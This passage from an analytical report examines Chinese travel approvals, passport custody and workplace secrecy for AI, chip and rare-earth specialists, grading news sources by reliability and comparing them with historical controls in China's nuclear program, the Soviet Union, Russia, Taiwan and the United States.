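Bloomberg reported in a follow-up on 28 September 2026 that agencies had begun telling prominent startup founders and heads of strategically important AI-related companies about wider restrictions. According to The Business Times, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval from Beijing even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said departments had already notified several people, and the sources expected the list to grow. The industry ministry again did not reply.

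Most of the people in this story head companies, so rank evidently still matters when officials judge importance. The standard also seems stricter than in May, since it concerns executives whose work officials consider paramount to state security. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the families of everyone already on the list would have to comply.

The Business Times reports that families of leading university researchers, nuclear scientists and state-firm executives have faced similar limits for years, since before the AI rule. Officials therefore seem to have extended the practice from state programs to private companies.

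The rule makes more sense as a way to stop a household from emigrating together. Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to stop critical know-how from leaving, but that doesn't explain restricting a ten-year-old, who has none. If officials let an executive attend a meeting in Singapore but keep his wife and daughter in China, he has a strong reason to come back. This is an inference, and no source has described officials using the rule that way.

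Events after September have added little to the evidence. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that several new arrivals in Singapore cited the curbs on relatives as a reason not to go back. They pointed to "reports" of the restrictions rather than a notice sent to them or their families. This shows that people in the industry believe the reports, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

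### How one report becomes dozens of pages

Many web pages discuss DeepSeek and its employees' passports, and readers may mistake them for independent sources. The travel story originally came from three unnamed people. Later reports repeated it without adding new sources and introduced errors.

Firstpost correctly reported that High-Flyer held the passports, but ended with "By seizing passports, China is defending its AI technology." Novyny.LIVE's *DeepSeek developers now under travel restrictions from China* retold Firstpost's version, stating in the text that High-Flyer took the passports but in one heading that China did. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* stated that High-Flyer had been "compelled" to store the documents, which assumes an order that The Decoder treats as unconfirmed.

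The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, then says that High-Flyer did. The newspaper cites the technology site TechCrunch, among others. DigiBanglaTech's *China's Tightened Tactics on AI* (2025) also draws on TechCrunch and names only High-Flyer as keeping the passports, so the claim about the government was probably added when the story was retold.

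The Information wrote, in its own words, that DeepSeek had earned "a status akin to national treasure." Firstpost similarly changed this into a label given by Xi Jinping's administration.

Bloomberg's May story changed even more in retelling. The version in The Straits Times mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises, but The Next Web reported that private firms were asking top engineers to surrender their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets. The Verge gave almost the same reason for DeepSeek's restrictions in 2025, so The Next Web may have carried that older case into its new story. It also wrote that the controls had begun at DeepSeek "earlier this year," but they had begun the year before.

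AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026) changed the date of the DeepSeek passport measures to December 2025. It summarized the new rule as "No clearance, no boarding pass," although Bloomberg had not reported how the rule would be enforced. AI Productivity's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for AI Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek* recast the approval rule as China "blocking" researchers from travelling and changed the reported aim to stopping American and European companies from poaching them.

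The September story was published in several languages within two days. Hong Kong's etnet published *中國升級頂尖AI人才海外出行限制，配偶子女也受限* (2026) the same day and kept Bloomberg's caution about which families the rule covered. The Ukrainian site InternetUA followed on 29 September and the Russian site SecurityLab on 30 September. Slovenia's Monitor stated in its headline, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), that top AI experts may not travel abroad, although its text explained that they need permission.

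The Asia Business Daily's *AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek Now Require Approval to Leave China* and Nusca's article in Fortune both repeated Bloomberg's description of the approval rule accurately. Retellings that contained errors usually made the controls look harsher or more official than the original did. The table therefore grades each claim by its earliest known source, regardless of how many sites repeated it.

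| Claim | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Officials advised AI leaders against trips to the United States | The Wall Street Journal, unnamed people | Fairly good |
| DeepSeek restricted travel by some developers | The Information, three unnamed people | Fairly good |
| High-Flyer held some passports | The Information, as Firstpost and others relay it | Fairly good, but who ordered it is unknown |
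| Officials told headhunters to avoid DeepSeek | Noqta, no named source | Weak |
| Officials barred two Manus founders from leaving | Financial Times, then Lianhe Zaobao, with separate sources | Strong |
| Some private-sector AI staff need travel approval | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Fairly good, but from one newsroom |
| Some executives' relatives need approval | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Fairly good, but from one newsroom |
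| The state confiscated DeepSeek's passports | The Asia Business Daily, which also names High-Flyer | Poor |
| Private AI firms in general collect passports | The Next Web, citing Bloomberg | Poor, since Bloomberg's text does not report it |

The four newsrooms corroborate one another's finding that officials or companies were trying to keep AI specialists from travelling freely. They don't confirm one another's details, because each reported a different measure. For example, the Journal's report on travel advice doesn't confirm what Bloomberg's sources said about travel approval.

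### The official case and the objections

Officials have publicly defended some related decisions, but the reports quote none defending the approval list itself. On Manus, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the government supports companies that operate and cooperate across borders, provided they follow Chinese law and its procedures. Global Times, citing industry analysts, wrote that the review applies one legal framework to all cross-border investment and targets no particular country or company.

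The Manus case also shows why officials worry. According to Global Times, the company moved its operations to Singapore, kept only the core technical staff from a much larger domestic team and stopped serving China. Meta announced its purchase of the company about five months after the move. If the founders and engineers had needed permission to travel, officials would have had a chance to object before the team left.

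Officials blocked the Manus sale without a travel list. They used an investment review and, according to the Financial Times, an exit ban on two people, Xiao and Ji. This approach may not work as well again. Xiao and Ji were based in Singapore, and could be banned from leaving China because they went to Beijing when summoned. Other founders have seen what happened to them, and one who lives abroad might refuse a summons. Approval rules apply before people leave, so they do not depend on anyone coming back.

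The fear of foreign detention is also reasonable, given what happened to Meng. It is a good reason to warn a well-known executive about a trip to the United States, but a weaker reason to make a little-known researcher ask permission to visit Thailand.

One objection is that controls are the wrong way to keep people. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent. He spoke before Bloomberg's story on the approval rule appeared, but his point applies to it. Some of the founders in Singapore seem to agree, and the Hindustan Times article quotes one who called life in China "suffocating."

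Another objection is that the restrictions are unfair. The Next Web called the surrender of passports an exit ban "applied informally and without judicial review." Holding a passport is legally different from imposing an exit ban, and the site had little basis for saying that private firms in general were holding passports. But the complaint does fit the approval rule, because an engineer whose request goes unanswered may have no written decision to challenge and may not know which agency to ask.

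### What outsiders still don't know

Nobody outside the system has published a count of the people on the list. DeepSeek's restrictions in 2025 covered some of about 130 employees, and Bloomberg's September story mentions "several people" who had received notices about their families. The Next Web wrote that controls were growing to cover several thousand researchers, but Bloomberg's May story gives no such figure.

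It is also unclear who keeps the list or whether there is only one. Bloomberg refers to "government agencies" and "relevant authorities." Its request for comment from the industry ministry doesn't show that the ministry runs the system. The planning agency summoned the Manus founders, and local officials gave the advice in 2025. Several agencies may keep separate lists and disagree about who belongs on them.

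Most importantly, Bloomberg's stories don't report how many people have applied to travel, how long they wait or how often officials refuse. The stories also don't specify whether a weekend in Hong Kong requires approval. The rule is only a little stricter than a requirement to report travel if officials approve nearly every request within a few days, but it is close to an exit ban if they refuse or don't answer most requests.

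Outsiders know even less about restrictions at chip companies. Bloomberg reported in September that chip executives are among those whose relatives need approval, but it did not name any chip companies or say whether engineers who work for those executives face the same rule.

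## How are staff in Chinese chip programs restricted and watched?

Most of what outsiders know about controls on Chinese chip engineers comes from one investigation, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It describes a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers secretly built a prototype EUV lithography machine. Reuters' sources said staff worked under false names in isolated teams and spent nights at work, but the story doesn't mention any limit on travel abroad.

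The team finished the prototype in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said it fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates extreme ultraviolet light, but has not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The laboratory is part of a much larger effort that involves thousands of engineers at companies and state research institutes across China. Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, helps coordinate them. Reuters describes some controls at the laboratory and others in Huawei's own chip teams, but no source said that either place uses all of them.

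*The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, by Jacobs, calls the machine a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. According to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one of the company's own EUV machines had reached China. ASML had told Reuters that it never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, but this doesn't rule out a delivery through someone else. Neither dispute is about the staff, and a laboratory can guard its engineers closely whether or not their machine works.

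The evidence on staff controls is weaker than the level of detail suggests. Reuters checked some of its story against patent filings, auction listings, government policy documents and a recruitment notice. These support its reporting on hiring and components, but its account of the controls relies only on unnamed people. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions.

### False names in the Shenzhen laboratory

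One veteran Chinese engineer from ASML was surprised that his generous signing bonus came with an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised other former ASML colleagues, who were also working under aliases, and he was instructed to call them by those names. This account comes from one person familiar with his recruitment, though a second person independently confirmed to Reuters that recruits received false identity cards.

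The card was probably a building pass, not the state identity card that people in China use to board trains and open bank accounts. The second source said the cards were meant to hide recruits' identities from other workers inside the facility. If it was a pass, the engineer went back to his real name whenever he left the compound.

Using aliases inside the building makes sense if an engineer's career would reveal what the project is. A technician who knew the engineer's real name could look up his patents, see that he had spent years on ASML's light sources, and work out what the large machine on the factory floor was for. Aliases don't hide ASML veterans from former colleagues who recognise them, so any veteran who later talked could name the others he had recognised.

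Aliases might also protect recruits from their former employer. ASML's staff sign non-disclosure agreements, but the company has trouble enforcing them across borders, and European privacy laws limit how far it can track former employees. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support.

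A recruit therefore has little to fear from ASML's lawyers while he stays in China. But the risk of being sued if he visits the Netherlands could keep him in China even without a Chinese travel rule. Reuters could not determine whether anyone has taken legal action against former ASML staff in the lithography program.

Both people who described the laboratory's secrecy said that nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the staff were building, or even that they were there. A recruit in Shenzhen would therefore need a cover story, whereas engineers who design missile parts can usually tell relatives which institute employs them. Reuters doesn't report what recruits were supposed to tell their families, or whether the families moved with them.

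The same two people said the work was classified under national security. If the state has formally classified it, the engineers are secret-related personnel, and the State Secrets Law requires them to get approval for every trip abroad. This requirement quite likely applies to them, but that is an inference from the law. No source described travel approval, passport custody or an exit ban at the laboratory.

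### Cameras over the desks

A team of about 100 recent university graduates takes apart components from EUV and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and tries to put them back together. A camera films each desk, which Reuters describes as a way to document this work.

Filming helps staff reassemble equipment they have taken apart. Working without a manual, a graduate may remove dozens of pieces from a second-hand wafer stage, which moves the silicon disc under the light. If the last few don't fit when she rebuilds it, she can check the recording to see which way round they were. A colleague can also use the recording to repeat the job. Staff who successfully reassemble a component receive a bonus.

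A security officer could still use the recordings, which would show anyone photographing a part or putting it in a bag, and the people at those desks presumably behave accordingly. But Reuters doesn't report that anyone reviews the footage for security, and it doesn't say whether the graduates use aliases or work in the same compound as the ASML veterans.

### Huawei's chip teams

Employees on Huawei's semiconductor teams often sleep on site and cannot go home during the work week, according to four people familiar with the company's operations cited by Reuters. Teams with more sensitive tasks also have limited access to their phones. Reuters doesn't specify whether they hand in their phones each morning or just can't take them into certain rooms.

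One source said that Huawei also isolates the teams from each other to keep the project confidential, and that they don't know what other teams are working on. Few employees know how large the whole effort is.

The source said the teams were separated for secrecy, but Reuters reports no reason for the rule about sleeping on site. Huawei may want longer working days because it has been under American export restrictions since 2019 and needs replacements for foreign equipment. Engineers under this rule spend five days a week mostly among colleagues. On weekends they can see their families and, presumably, use their phones.

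| Measure | Where it applied | Who described it to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity cards in false names | Shenzhen laboratory | Two people, separately |
| Using colleagues' aliases | Shenzhen laboratory | One person familiar with a recruit |
| Hiding the work and the staff's presence | Shenzhen laboratory | Two people |
| Cameras over desks | About 100 graduates, site not stated | Unnamed people, number unclear |
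| Sleeping on site in the work week | Huawei's semiconductor teams | People familiar with Huawei |
| Limited phone access | Huawei's more sensitive teams | People familiar with Huawei |
| Teams isolated from each other | Huawei | One person |
| Travel approval, passport custody or exit bans | Not reported for either | Nobody |

### Hiring people who have lived abroad

Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machine to build the prototype would have been nearly impossible without people who had learned their trade at the company. Recruiters especially targeted recently retired engineers born in China, because they know sensitive technology but face fewer professional constraints than current employees. Two Chinese nationals still working for ASML in the Netherlands said that Huawei recruiters had also approached them since at least 2020.

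In 2019, China began aggressively recruiting semiconductor experts who worked abroad. Government policy documents that Reuters reviewed offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. A core-grade employee at Nanchang Hangkong University gets a secrecy allowance of 300 yuan a month, so the smallest of these bonuses equals more than 800 years of the allowance. The bonuses evidently pay for rare skills and the trouble of moving, not for secrecy, which is a condition of the job.

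Having to repay a large bonus might also keep an engineer from resigning early. Reuters doesn't report whether the contracts require repayment.

Secrecy varies widely across the lithography effort. The recruits in Shenzhen used aliases, but the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, which worked on the prototype's optical system, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, now leads a team at another state optics institute, in Shanghai. The team has filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters names him as one of the recruits from abroad but doesn't say he worked in the Shenzhen laboratory.

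Hiring from ASML is hard to reconcile with normal vetting for secret work. Nanchang's rulebook bars candidates whose spouse has settled abroad, and an engineer who spent twenty years near ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven may well have a Dutch wife or children at Dutch schools. A lithography program that applied the same rule would lose some of its best candidates. Its managers could grant exceptions or try to bring the whole family to China, which the housing subsidies would make easier. No source has described how managers vet recruits from ASML.

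Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quoted one China watcher who called the prototype a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Dutch defence ministry told Reuters that the government was developing policies to require knowledge institutions to screen staff before giving them access to sensitive technology. Such screening can keep some people from gaining this knowledge, but it doesn't address retired engineers who already have it.

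### Why a foreign passport weakens control

Two people familiar with China's recruitment told Reuters that some returning engineers who had become citizens of another country received Chinese passports and could keep their foreign citizenship. China officially prohibits dual citizenship, and it did not answer questions about the passports. The two people did not say how many engineers received them, and Reuters doesn't link the practice specifically to the Shenzhen laboratory.

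Chinese law gives officials more power to stop citizens from leaving the country than to stop foreigners. For foreigners, CISTEC cites Article 28 of the exit law, which applies to criminal defendants and suspects and to people whom another law or regulation bars from leaving. It thinks the article could cover a foreigner who breaks export-control rules.

If a Chinese engineer resigns from a lithography project, officials could impose an exit ban merely because her managers worry about what she knows, even if she has committed no offence. To stop a Dutch engineer in the same position from flying home, they would need a criminal case or some other specific legal ground. They might find one, because Chinese secrecy and espionage laws are broad, but opening a case against a foreign citizen can also start a dispute with her government.

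Taking an engineer's passport is less effective if she is a Dutch citizen. China can refuse to renew a Chinese passport but not a Dutch one, and if her employer locks hers away, the Dutch consulate can issue another. She would still have to get past Chinese border control. Once in the Netherlands, she could stay permanently, whereas a Chinese engineer on a short-stay visa would eventually have to go home or ask for permission to remain.

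A Chinese passport would give the state back some of this control. Officials could treat her as a Chinese citizen, apply the broader exit-ban rules and refuse Dutch diplomats access to her if they detained her. It would also help satisfy the rule that private firms must normally use Chinese nationals for secret work. But she would still have the right to live in the Netherlands if she ever got there.

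Officials may have issued the passports to attract returnees rather than to control them. Returnees who hold one can live in China without visas or residence permits, which makes a job offer more attractive. The sources who described the practice gave no reason for it.

An engineer with foreign citizenship is also subject to another country's orders, which a Chinese manager can do little to block. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence for Americans who support the development or production of chips at certain Chinese plants. Naura, a Beijing maker of chip equipment, told its American engineers to stop research and development work immediately, a source told the South China Morning Post.

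### Rare-earth experts and their passports

Reports of passport custody are more specific for the rare earth industry, which Beijing also considers strategic. Rare earths are 17 metals used in the magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and jet engines, and China processes more than 90 percent of the world's supply.

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that China's commerce ministry had asked rare-earth companies for lists of their technical specialists. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*, the lists had to include each person's expertise, education, research experience and personal details. The ministry wanted a national catalogue of experts to track them and prevent leaks abroad.

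One of the people The Wall Street Journal spoke to said that some experts had to hand their passports to their companies or to local authorities, according to TipRanks' *China asks rare-earth companies for information on experts, WSJ reports*. The Journal's headline, which The Wire China reproduced in its news roundup, made the stronger, unqualified claim that China was "taking away passports."

A year later, Reuters supported the claim with three sources. McDowell News' *A degree in rare earths?* reprints the Reuters story, which reported that some technicians were ordered to surrender their passports and that China had limited contact between people in the industry and foreigners. The sources did not identify the government body that took the passports. They said the crackdown intensified after the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025. Business Today (2026) reported that the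 passports were surrendered after the tariffs, but the Reuters wording allows for an earlier start.

The two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people, and the ministries that Reuters contacted did not respond. Still, the evidence that some rare-earth experts' passports are being held is stronger than the evidence for any report about passports at a chip company. It is unclear how many experts are affected and whether they get their passports back for approved trips.

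In the rare-earth case, the ministry identified the people to control by asking employers, who already know which of their technicians would be hard to replace. This method doesn't require grading posts under the State Secrets Law. Agencies that pick out individual AI specialists could use it too, but no source has described them doing so.

Rare-earth refining is an industrial business, so the measure reached people outside research laboratories. Constantine Karayannopoulos, who used to run two rare-earth companies, told Reuters that graduates he hired in China were productive immediately, while those he hired elsewhere needed three years of training. A foreign refiner could save much of that time by hiring a few experienced Chinese technicians, which helps explain why the state would care about these workers.

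### Travel limits at named chip companies

No solid public report describes a travel rule at any of China's best-known chip firms: the contract chipmaker SMIC, the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT, and the lithography company SMEE. Reports about China's effort to build its own lithography machines mention SiCarrier, an equipment maker that Huawei backs, but don't discuss its employees' travel. Bloomberg's September story on executives' families doesn't name any chipmakers either.

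Some engineers at state-owned chip firms probably do need permission to travel, for reasons unrelated to chips. According to Deccan Herald, authorities have ordered some employees of state-owned enterprises, and even some government contractors, to hand in their passports. Some cities make retirees wait two years to get theirs back. A state-owned toolmaker that followed these rules would hold its engineers' passports, just as some schools hold those of kindergarten teachers. This might go unreported because it would be so ordinary.

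State research institutes can be stricter. For example, the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, which has no part in the chip effort, issued rules for private travel in 2019. It generally refuses private trips abroad for core-grade secret-related personnel. Other staff on a police register can normally make one private trip a year, and unregistered staff can make two. The limit rises to three for people with special family circumstances, such as a spouse posted abroad.

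The academy must register three groups with the police office that handles exit and entry: senior managers, all secret-related personnel and anyone whose work involves industry secrets. The police then know whose travel is sensitive, so an engineer can't easily get around her employer by applying for a new passport herself. The rules also cover retired staff still in their post-employment secrecy period.

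The optics institutes in Changchun and Shanghai may have similar rules, since they are also state bodies and some of their work is probably secret. But each institute sets its own limits, so a mapping academy's quota of one trip a year may not apply to a lithography researcher.

### From a laboratory to a production fab

The Shenzhen building that a heading in the Reuters story calls "China's EUV fab" is a laboratory with a prototype that has not made a chip. A production fab would run day and night in shifts, and many of its workers would have ordinary industrial jobs. No source has described the staff rules of a secret production fab, so what follows is inference from the laboratory, Huawei and other industries.

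False names would be less useful in a fab than in the laboratory, where they hide a few people whose famous careers could reveal the laboratory's purpose. Most fab operators have no such history. Aliases would also confuse training records, payroll and shift handovers, which all depend on knowing who did what. Managers might reserve them for a handful of former ASML engineers.

Keeping teams from sharing information would also be harder in a fab than in a laboratory. A laboratory can have separate teams work on the light source and the mirrors until the parts have to be joined. In a fab, each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a fault caused by one machine may not show up until several machines later. Engineers have to compare data from different machines to trace it.

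JP Morgan Chase analysts, quoted by Potkin in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, wrote of China's new DUV machines that making a handful is different from making tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, which have to perform reliably over thousands of production runs. Managers could still keep the customer secret from staff, but they could hardly hide what happens at the next machine without accepting more defects.

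Huawei's rule about sleeping on site might carry over to a working fab more easily. The company has sent employees to fabrication plants as well as offices and research centres, so some may already live under the rule at a working fab, although Reuters doesn't specify the sites. A plant that never closes could house its shift workers in dormitories for weeks at a time. But they would eventually go on leave, and in a workforce of thousands, some would be at home every week of the year.

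Suppliers' staff would be the hardest group to restrict and monitor. A modern fab can depend heavily on engineers who work for its equipment suppliers. In 2022, when the US export controls took effect, US equipment firms withdrew staff from YMTC, according to the South China Morning Post. A covert fab could avoid foreign suppliers by buying Chinese machines, but it would then need Chinese service engineers.

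Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that now makes DUV machines, illustrates the difficulty. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, but Potkin identified it through one source, and corporate and recruitment records showed that it shared an address with a lithography start-up. The Information reported that the unnamed maker of these machines planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. If a covert fab also bought one, the engineer who repaired it might spend the rest of the month at those companies' ordinary plants. The covert fab's managers could search his bag and take his phone at the gate, but they could not require him to live on site all year.

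Deliveries pose a similar problem. The Shenzhen project buys second-hand parts, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. A fab needs a steady supply of gases, chemicals and spare parts, and even if an intermediary keeps the fab's name off an invoice, the delivery driver still needs its location.

Passport custody would be the easiest control to extend to a whole fab. The reports about rare-earth technicians and state employees suggest that authorities already use it on ordinary workforces, and an employer needs little more than a staff list and a secure place to keep the passports. To also cover the repair engineer and the driver, someone would have to tell their own employers that the trips were sensitive, and those employers would have to collect the passports.

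## How did nuclear and missile programs restrict their staff, and did it work?

China has hidden an industrial workforce before. From 1958 it developed its first nuclear weapons at a base on the grasslands of Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, where drivers and builders worked alongside physicists. The Soviet Union ran secret programs for decades and often refused to let former staff emigrate. Both countries were good at keeping staff at home, but this did not always protect their secrets. Three insiders from other programs and periods show why. Adolf Tolkachev passed on Soviet radar secrets without leaving Moscow. Mordechai Vanunu left Israel and then described its nuclear weapons to a newspaper. Shahram Amiri disappeared on a trip from Iran, but he may have been passing on information for years before he left.

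### The weapons base in Qinghai

According to *Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), construction of the base, Factory 221, began in August 1958 and was largely complete by June 1964. China exploded its first atomic bomb that October.

The closed zone covered 1,170 square kilometres, and outsiders knew it as the Qinghai Mine (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Shi Chuangui, a technician who arrived in 1963, recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Factory’ emerges from cloud of secrecy* that his only address was "Mining Area, Mailbox 210."

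The most detailed description of the base's security comes from *The Agony of Jinyintan* (Yin, 2021), written by a former Qinghai police official. Yin writes that the base had its own police bureau, which outsiders did not know existed. Staff could not discuss their work with other units, and different units had to take different routes to work. Soldiers guarded every building, and only a few leaders and experts had passes that let them walk around freely.

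Security staff also read incoming and outgoing mail, perhaps without the writers knowing. Most people who revealed secrets did so by accident, but they could still lose their jobs, be sent to a labour camp or receive a criminal sentence.

This compartmentation worked well. Most of the staff did not know they were building a bomb, and Shi suspected it only when he heard that one had exploded. The Los Angeles Times puts the workforce at 30,000, but that may be the total over the base's lifetime, because Wang and Zheng give a similar figure for everyone who ever worked there.

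Families who stayed behind knew little about where their relatives were. Other families moved to the base. Shi's wife joined him after two years. Lin Jiuxing, the son of one of the first workers, came with his mother and sisters, attended the base's technical school and then worked in its transport department. Moving families inside the zone gave staff fewer reasons to leave and put the relatives most likely to overhear something under the same controls.

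Shi earned 82 yuan a month, including an 18-yuan allowance for keeping his work secret. He remembers going to bed hungry and digging up wild grass to eat, so the allowance can hardly have been the main reason people kept quiet.

Fear probably mattered more. Political vetting was standard for sensitive posts in Mao's China, but passing it gave no lasting protection. The Independent reports that political paranoia later spread through the nuclear project and that officials persecuted thousands of its scientists and technicians.

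In 1958 the state also forced 1,715 nomadic Tibetan families off the land around the nuclear base. That year, police in the surrounding county arrested more than 700 of its roughly 19,000 people over an alleged plot to rebel. Most of those arrested belonged to wolf-hunting teams. Yin considers the charges groundless and writes that protecting the base served as an added excuse.

The base had little need for travel approval or passport custody because few people in China, whatever their job, could travel abroad for private reasons before the 1980s. The same was true of the missile program developed alongside the bomb. Its leader, Qian Xuesen, had himself been under an exit ban in the United States. He was a leading rocket scientist there when the American authorities stopped him from leaving in 1950, and they kept him in the country for five years.

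Foreign governments found out about the Qinghai base anyway. Soviet experts had approved the site before Moscow withdrew its help, so Moscow knew its location when China and the Soviet Union became enemies. According to Yin, the CIA worked with Taiwan to fly spy planes over Qinghai and drop agents there. In 1964 an American satellite photographed preparations for China's first bomb test at a site in Xinjiang, about 600 miles from the base.

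Yin counts the satellite's discovery as a security failure. It was one, but it doesn't show that anyone on the staff had talked.

### Refusing exit in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union did much of its nuclear weapons work in closed cities. These were fenced towns that did not appear on public maps, and outsiders needed a permit to enter. Other secret institutes were in ordinary cities, including Moscow, where their staff lived among everyone else.

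The whole population needed permission to travel abroad. The Moscow Times (2014) describes this permission as essentially an exit visa from Communist Party officials, who told millions of people that they could never leave because they might reveal state secrets. The newspaper calls that reason a pretext.

People the authorities refused to let emigrate became known as refuseniks. Many were Jews who wanted to go to Israel. Officials often gave vague reasons for refusing. *Who Were the Refuseniks?* lists reasons including state secrets, parents' disapproval and "not feasible". Officials told some applicants to reapply in six months, others in five years, and a few not to reapply at all.

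Victor Brailovsky, a cyberneticist, and his wife Irma, a computer scientist, applied to leave the Soviet Union in 1972. Carr reports in *Soviets Urged to Shorten Life of State Secrets* that Victor got permission four years later but Irma did not. Officials said "she had been able during her work to listen and hear something secret." The couple reached Israel 15 years after they applied.

Such long waits were not unusual. Lev Ovsishcher, a colonel and decorated war veteran, also waited 15 years for permission to emigrate, which the authorities refused on secrecy grounds, according to JTA's *Six Long-term Refuseniks Get Permission to Emigrate* (1987). They stripped him of his rank when he first applied.

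Applying to emigrate could end a scientist's career. Chemistry World's *Scientists who applied to emigrate from the Soviet Union were refused exit* reports that institutes sometimes dismissed scientists on the day they applied. Applicants could lose access to laboratories and libraries, and many lost their doctorates. Some engineers who wanted to emigrate must have decided not to apply, so the system kept more people in the country than it formally refused.

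Secrets alone probably did not determine how long people waited, since much of what a computer scientist knew in 1972 was out of date by 1987. Diplomacy also played a part. According to JTA's *12 Refuseniks Receive Permission* (1989), Moscow granted a large batch of permissions in November 1988 as a goodwill gesture before Mikhail Gorbachev visited the United States.

Scientists who met in Brussels in Brailovsky's honour asked the Soviet Union to define in law how knowing secrets affected a person's rights. JTA's *State secrecy grounds for denying emigration comes under scrutiny* reports that they also wanted scientists to learn of any restriction before starting secret work, and wanted any refusal of permission to emigrate to last no more than a year. China's secrecy law still sets no maximum length for the secrecy period after employment ends.

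After the Soviet Union collapsed, officials kept refusing passports to some former secret workers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Passport Denied* describes a woman whose job had been to stamp "secret" on foreign journals. By 1995 any bookshop could sell those journals, but she still could not get a passport.

A year later, the Russian Federation (1996) adopted an exit law that lets citizens leave unless one of its listed grounds applies, such as past access to highly classified secrets. That restriction normally ends within five years of a person's last contact with the secrets, though a government commission can extend it to ten. JTA's *Post-communist Russia Denies Some Jews Permission to Leave* (1997) cites a monitoring group's count of about 60 Russian Jews whom officials were still refusing on secrecy grounds after the law was adopted, while most other applicants got their permits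 almost automatically.

Russia has since tightened its rules again. In 2010 it barred serving employees of the FSB, its domestic security service, from travelling abroad after a double agent exposed a network of Russian spies in the United States and Britain. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Fired FSB Agents From Traveling Abroad* (2019) reports that a later law barred dismissed employees from leaving the country for five years.

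Russians with access to state secrets must now also report foreign trips to the security services at least 30 days ahead, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB one month* (2024). Those under travel restrictions may still leave for humanitarian reasons, such as a death.

### Milder rules in Taiwan and the United States

Under rules that Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense revised in 2023, people who handled military secrets need approval for foreign trips for three years after they leave their posts. Their former unit can extend this period once, by up to three years. The limit on extensions doesn't apply to people who handled secrets about intelligence sources, which Taiwanese law protects permanently. Trips to mainland China fall under separate rules.

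In a sample list attached to the rules, the period is five years for a colonel who directs work involving the most sensitive secrets and three years for a major who plans exercises.

A former officer must apply at least 20 days before she leaves, stating the purpose of the trip, her destination and whom she will meet. Her old unit must reply in writing within ten days. If it refuses, it must give a reason and tell her how to appeal. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice has advised that agencies may also limit how long a trip lasts.

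Taiwan's defence ministry sends the immigration agency an updated list of names every day, so border officers can stop anyone on it who tries to leave without approval. Those who leave anyway can face up to two years in prison. In this respect, Taiwan may be stricter than China is with people who are not under an exit ban.

The rules also hold officials responsible for mistakenly putting someone on the list, as well as for leaving someone off. A Taiwanese official therefore has some reason not to restrict people unnecessarily, unlike a Chinese manager deciding whether to approve a trip.

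Knowing the end date also matters to the people affected. Irma Brailovsky could not have known in 1972 that she would wait 15 years to leave. Under Taiwan's limits, she could normally have left within six years of giving up her job, and an agency that refused her would have had to explain why.

The United States relies mainly on travel reporting. Under a 2017 directive, people with security clearances must tell their agency about private foreign trips in advance. The agency can disapprove a trip it considers too risky, and an employee who goes anyway may lose her clearance, which often means losing her job. Border officers do not normally stop her from leaving, so the system depends more on vetting and the threat of prosecution for giving away secrets.

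### Adolf Tolkachev, who never left Moscow

Adolf Tolkachev designed radar systems at a military research institute in Moscow and had a top secret clearance. Between 1978 and his arrest in 1985, he gave the CIA detailed information on Soviet fighter radars, missiles and other weapons. American military officials thought the first batches alone had saved them up to five years of research and development.

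*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) is the main account of the case, written by a retired CIA officer who used the agency's own files. Royden presents the case as a success but also records the agency's doubts and mistakes. He doesn't mention a travel rule for Tolkachev. All of Tolkachev's meetings with the CIA took place in Moscow, and he wrote that he had never seen America.

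Tolkachev had to find the Americans himself. In January 1977 he dropped a note into a car with American plates at a petrol station that diplomats used. The driver happened to be the head of the CIA's Moscow office, but CIA headquarters told him not to reply because the KGB, the Soviet security service, often sent false volunteers to trap American officers. This KGB tactic delayed the leak by more than a year, as Tolkachev had to approach Americans seven times before the agency spoke to him in March 1978.

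After that, he carried secret documents home under his coat on his lunch breaks, photographed them while his wife and son were out, and returned them in the afternoon. At one meeting in June 1980, he handed over almost 200 rolls of film.

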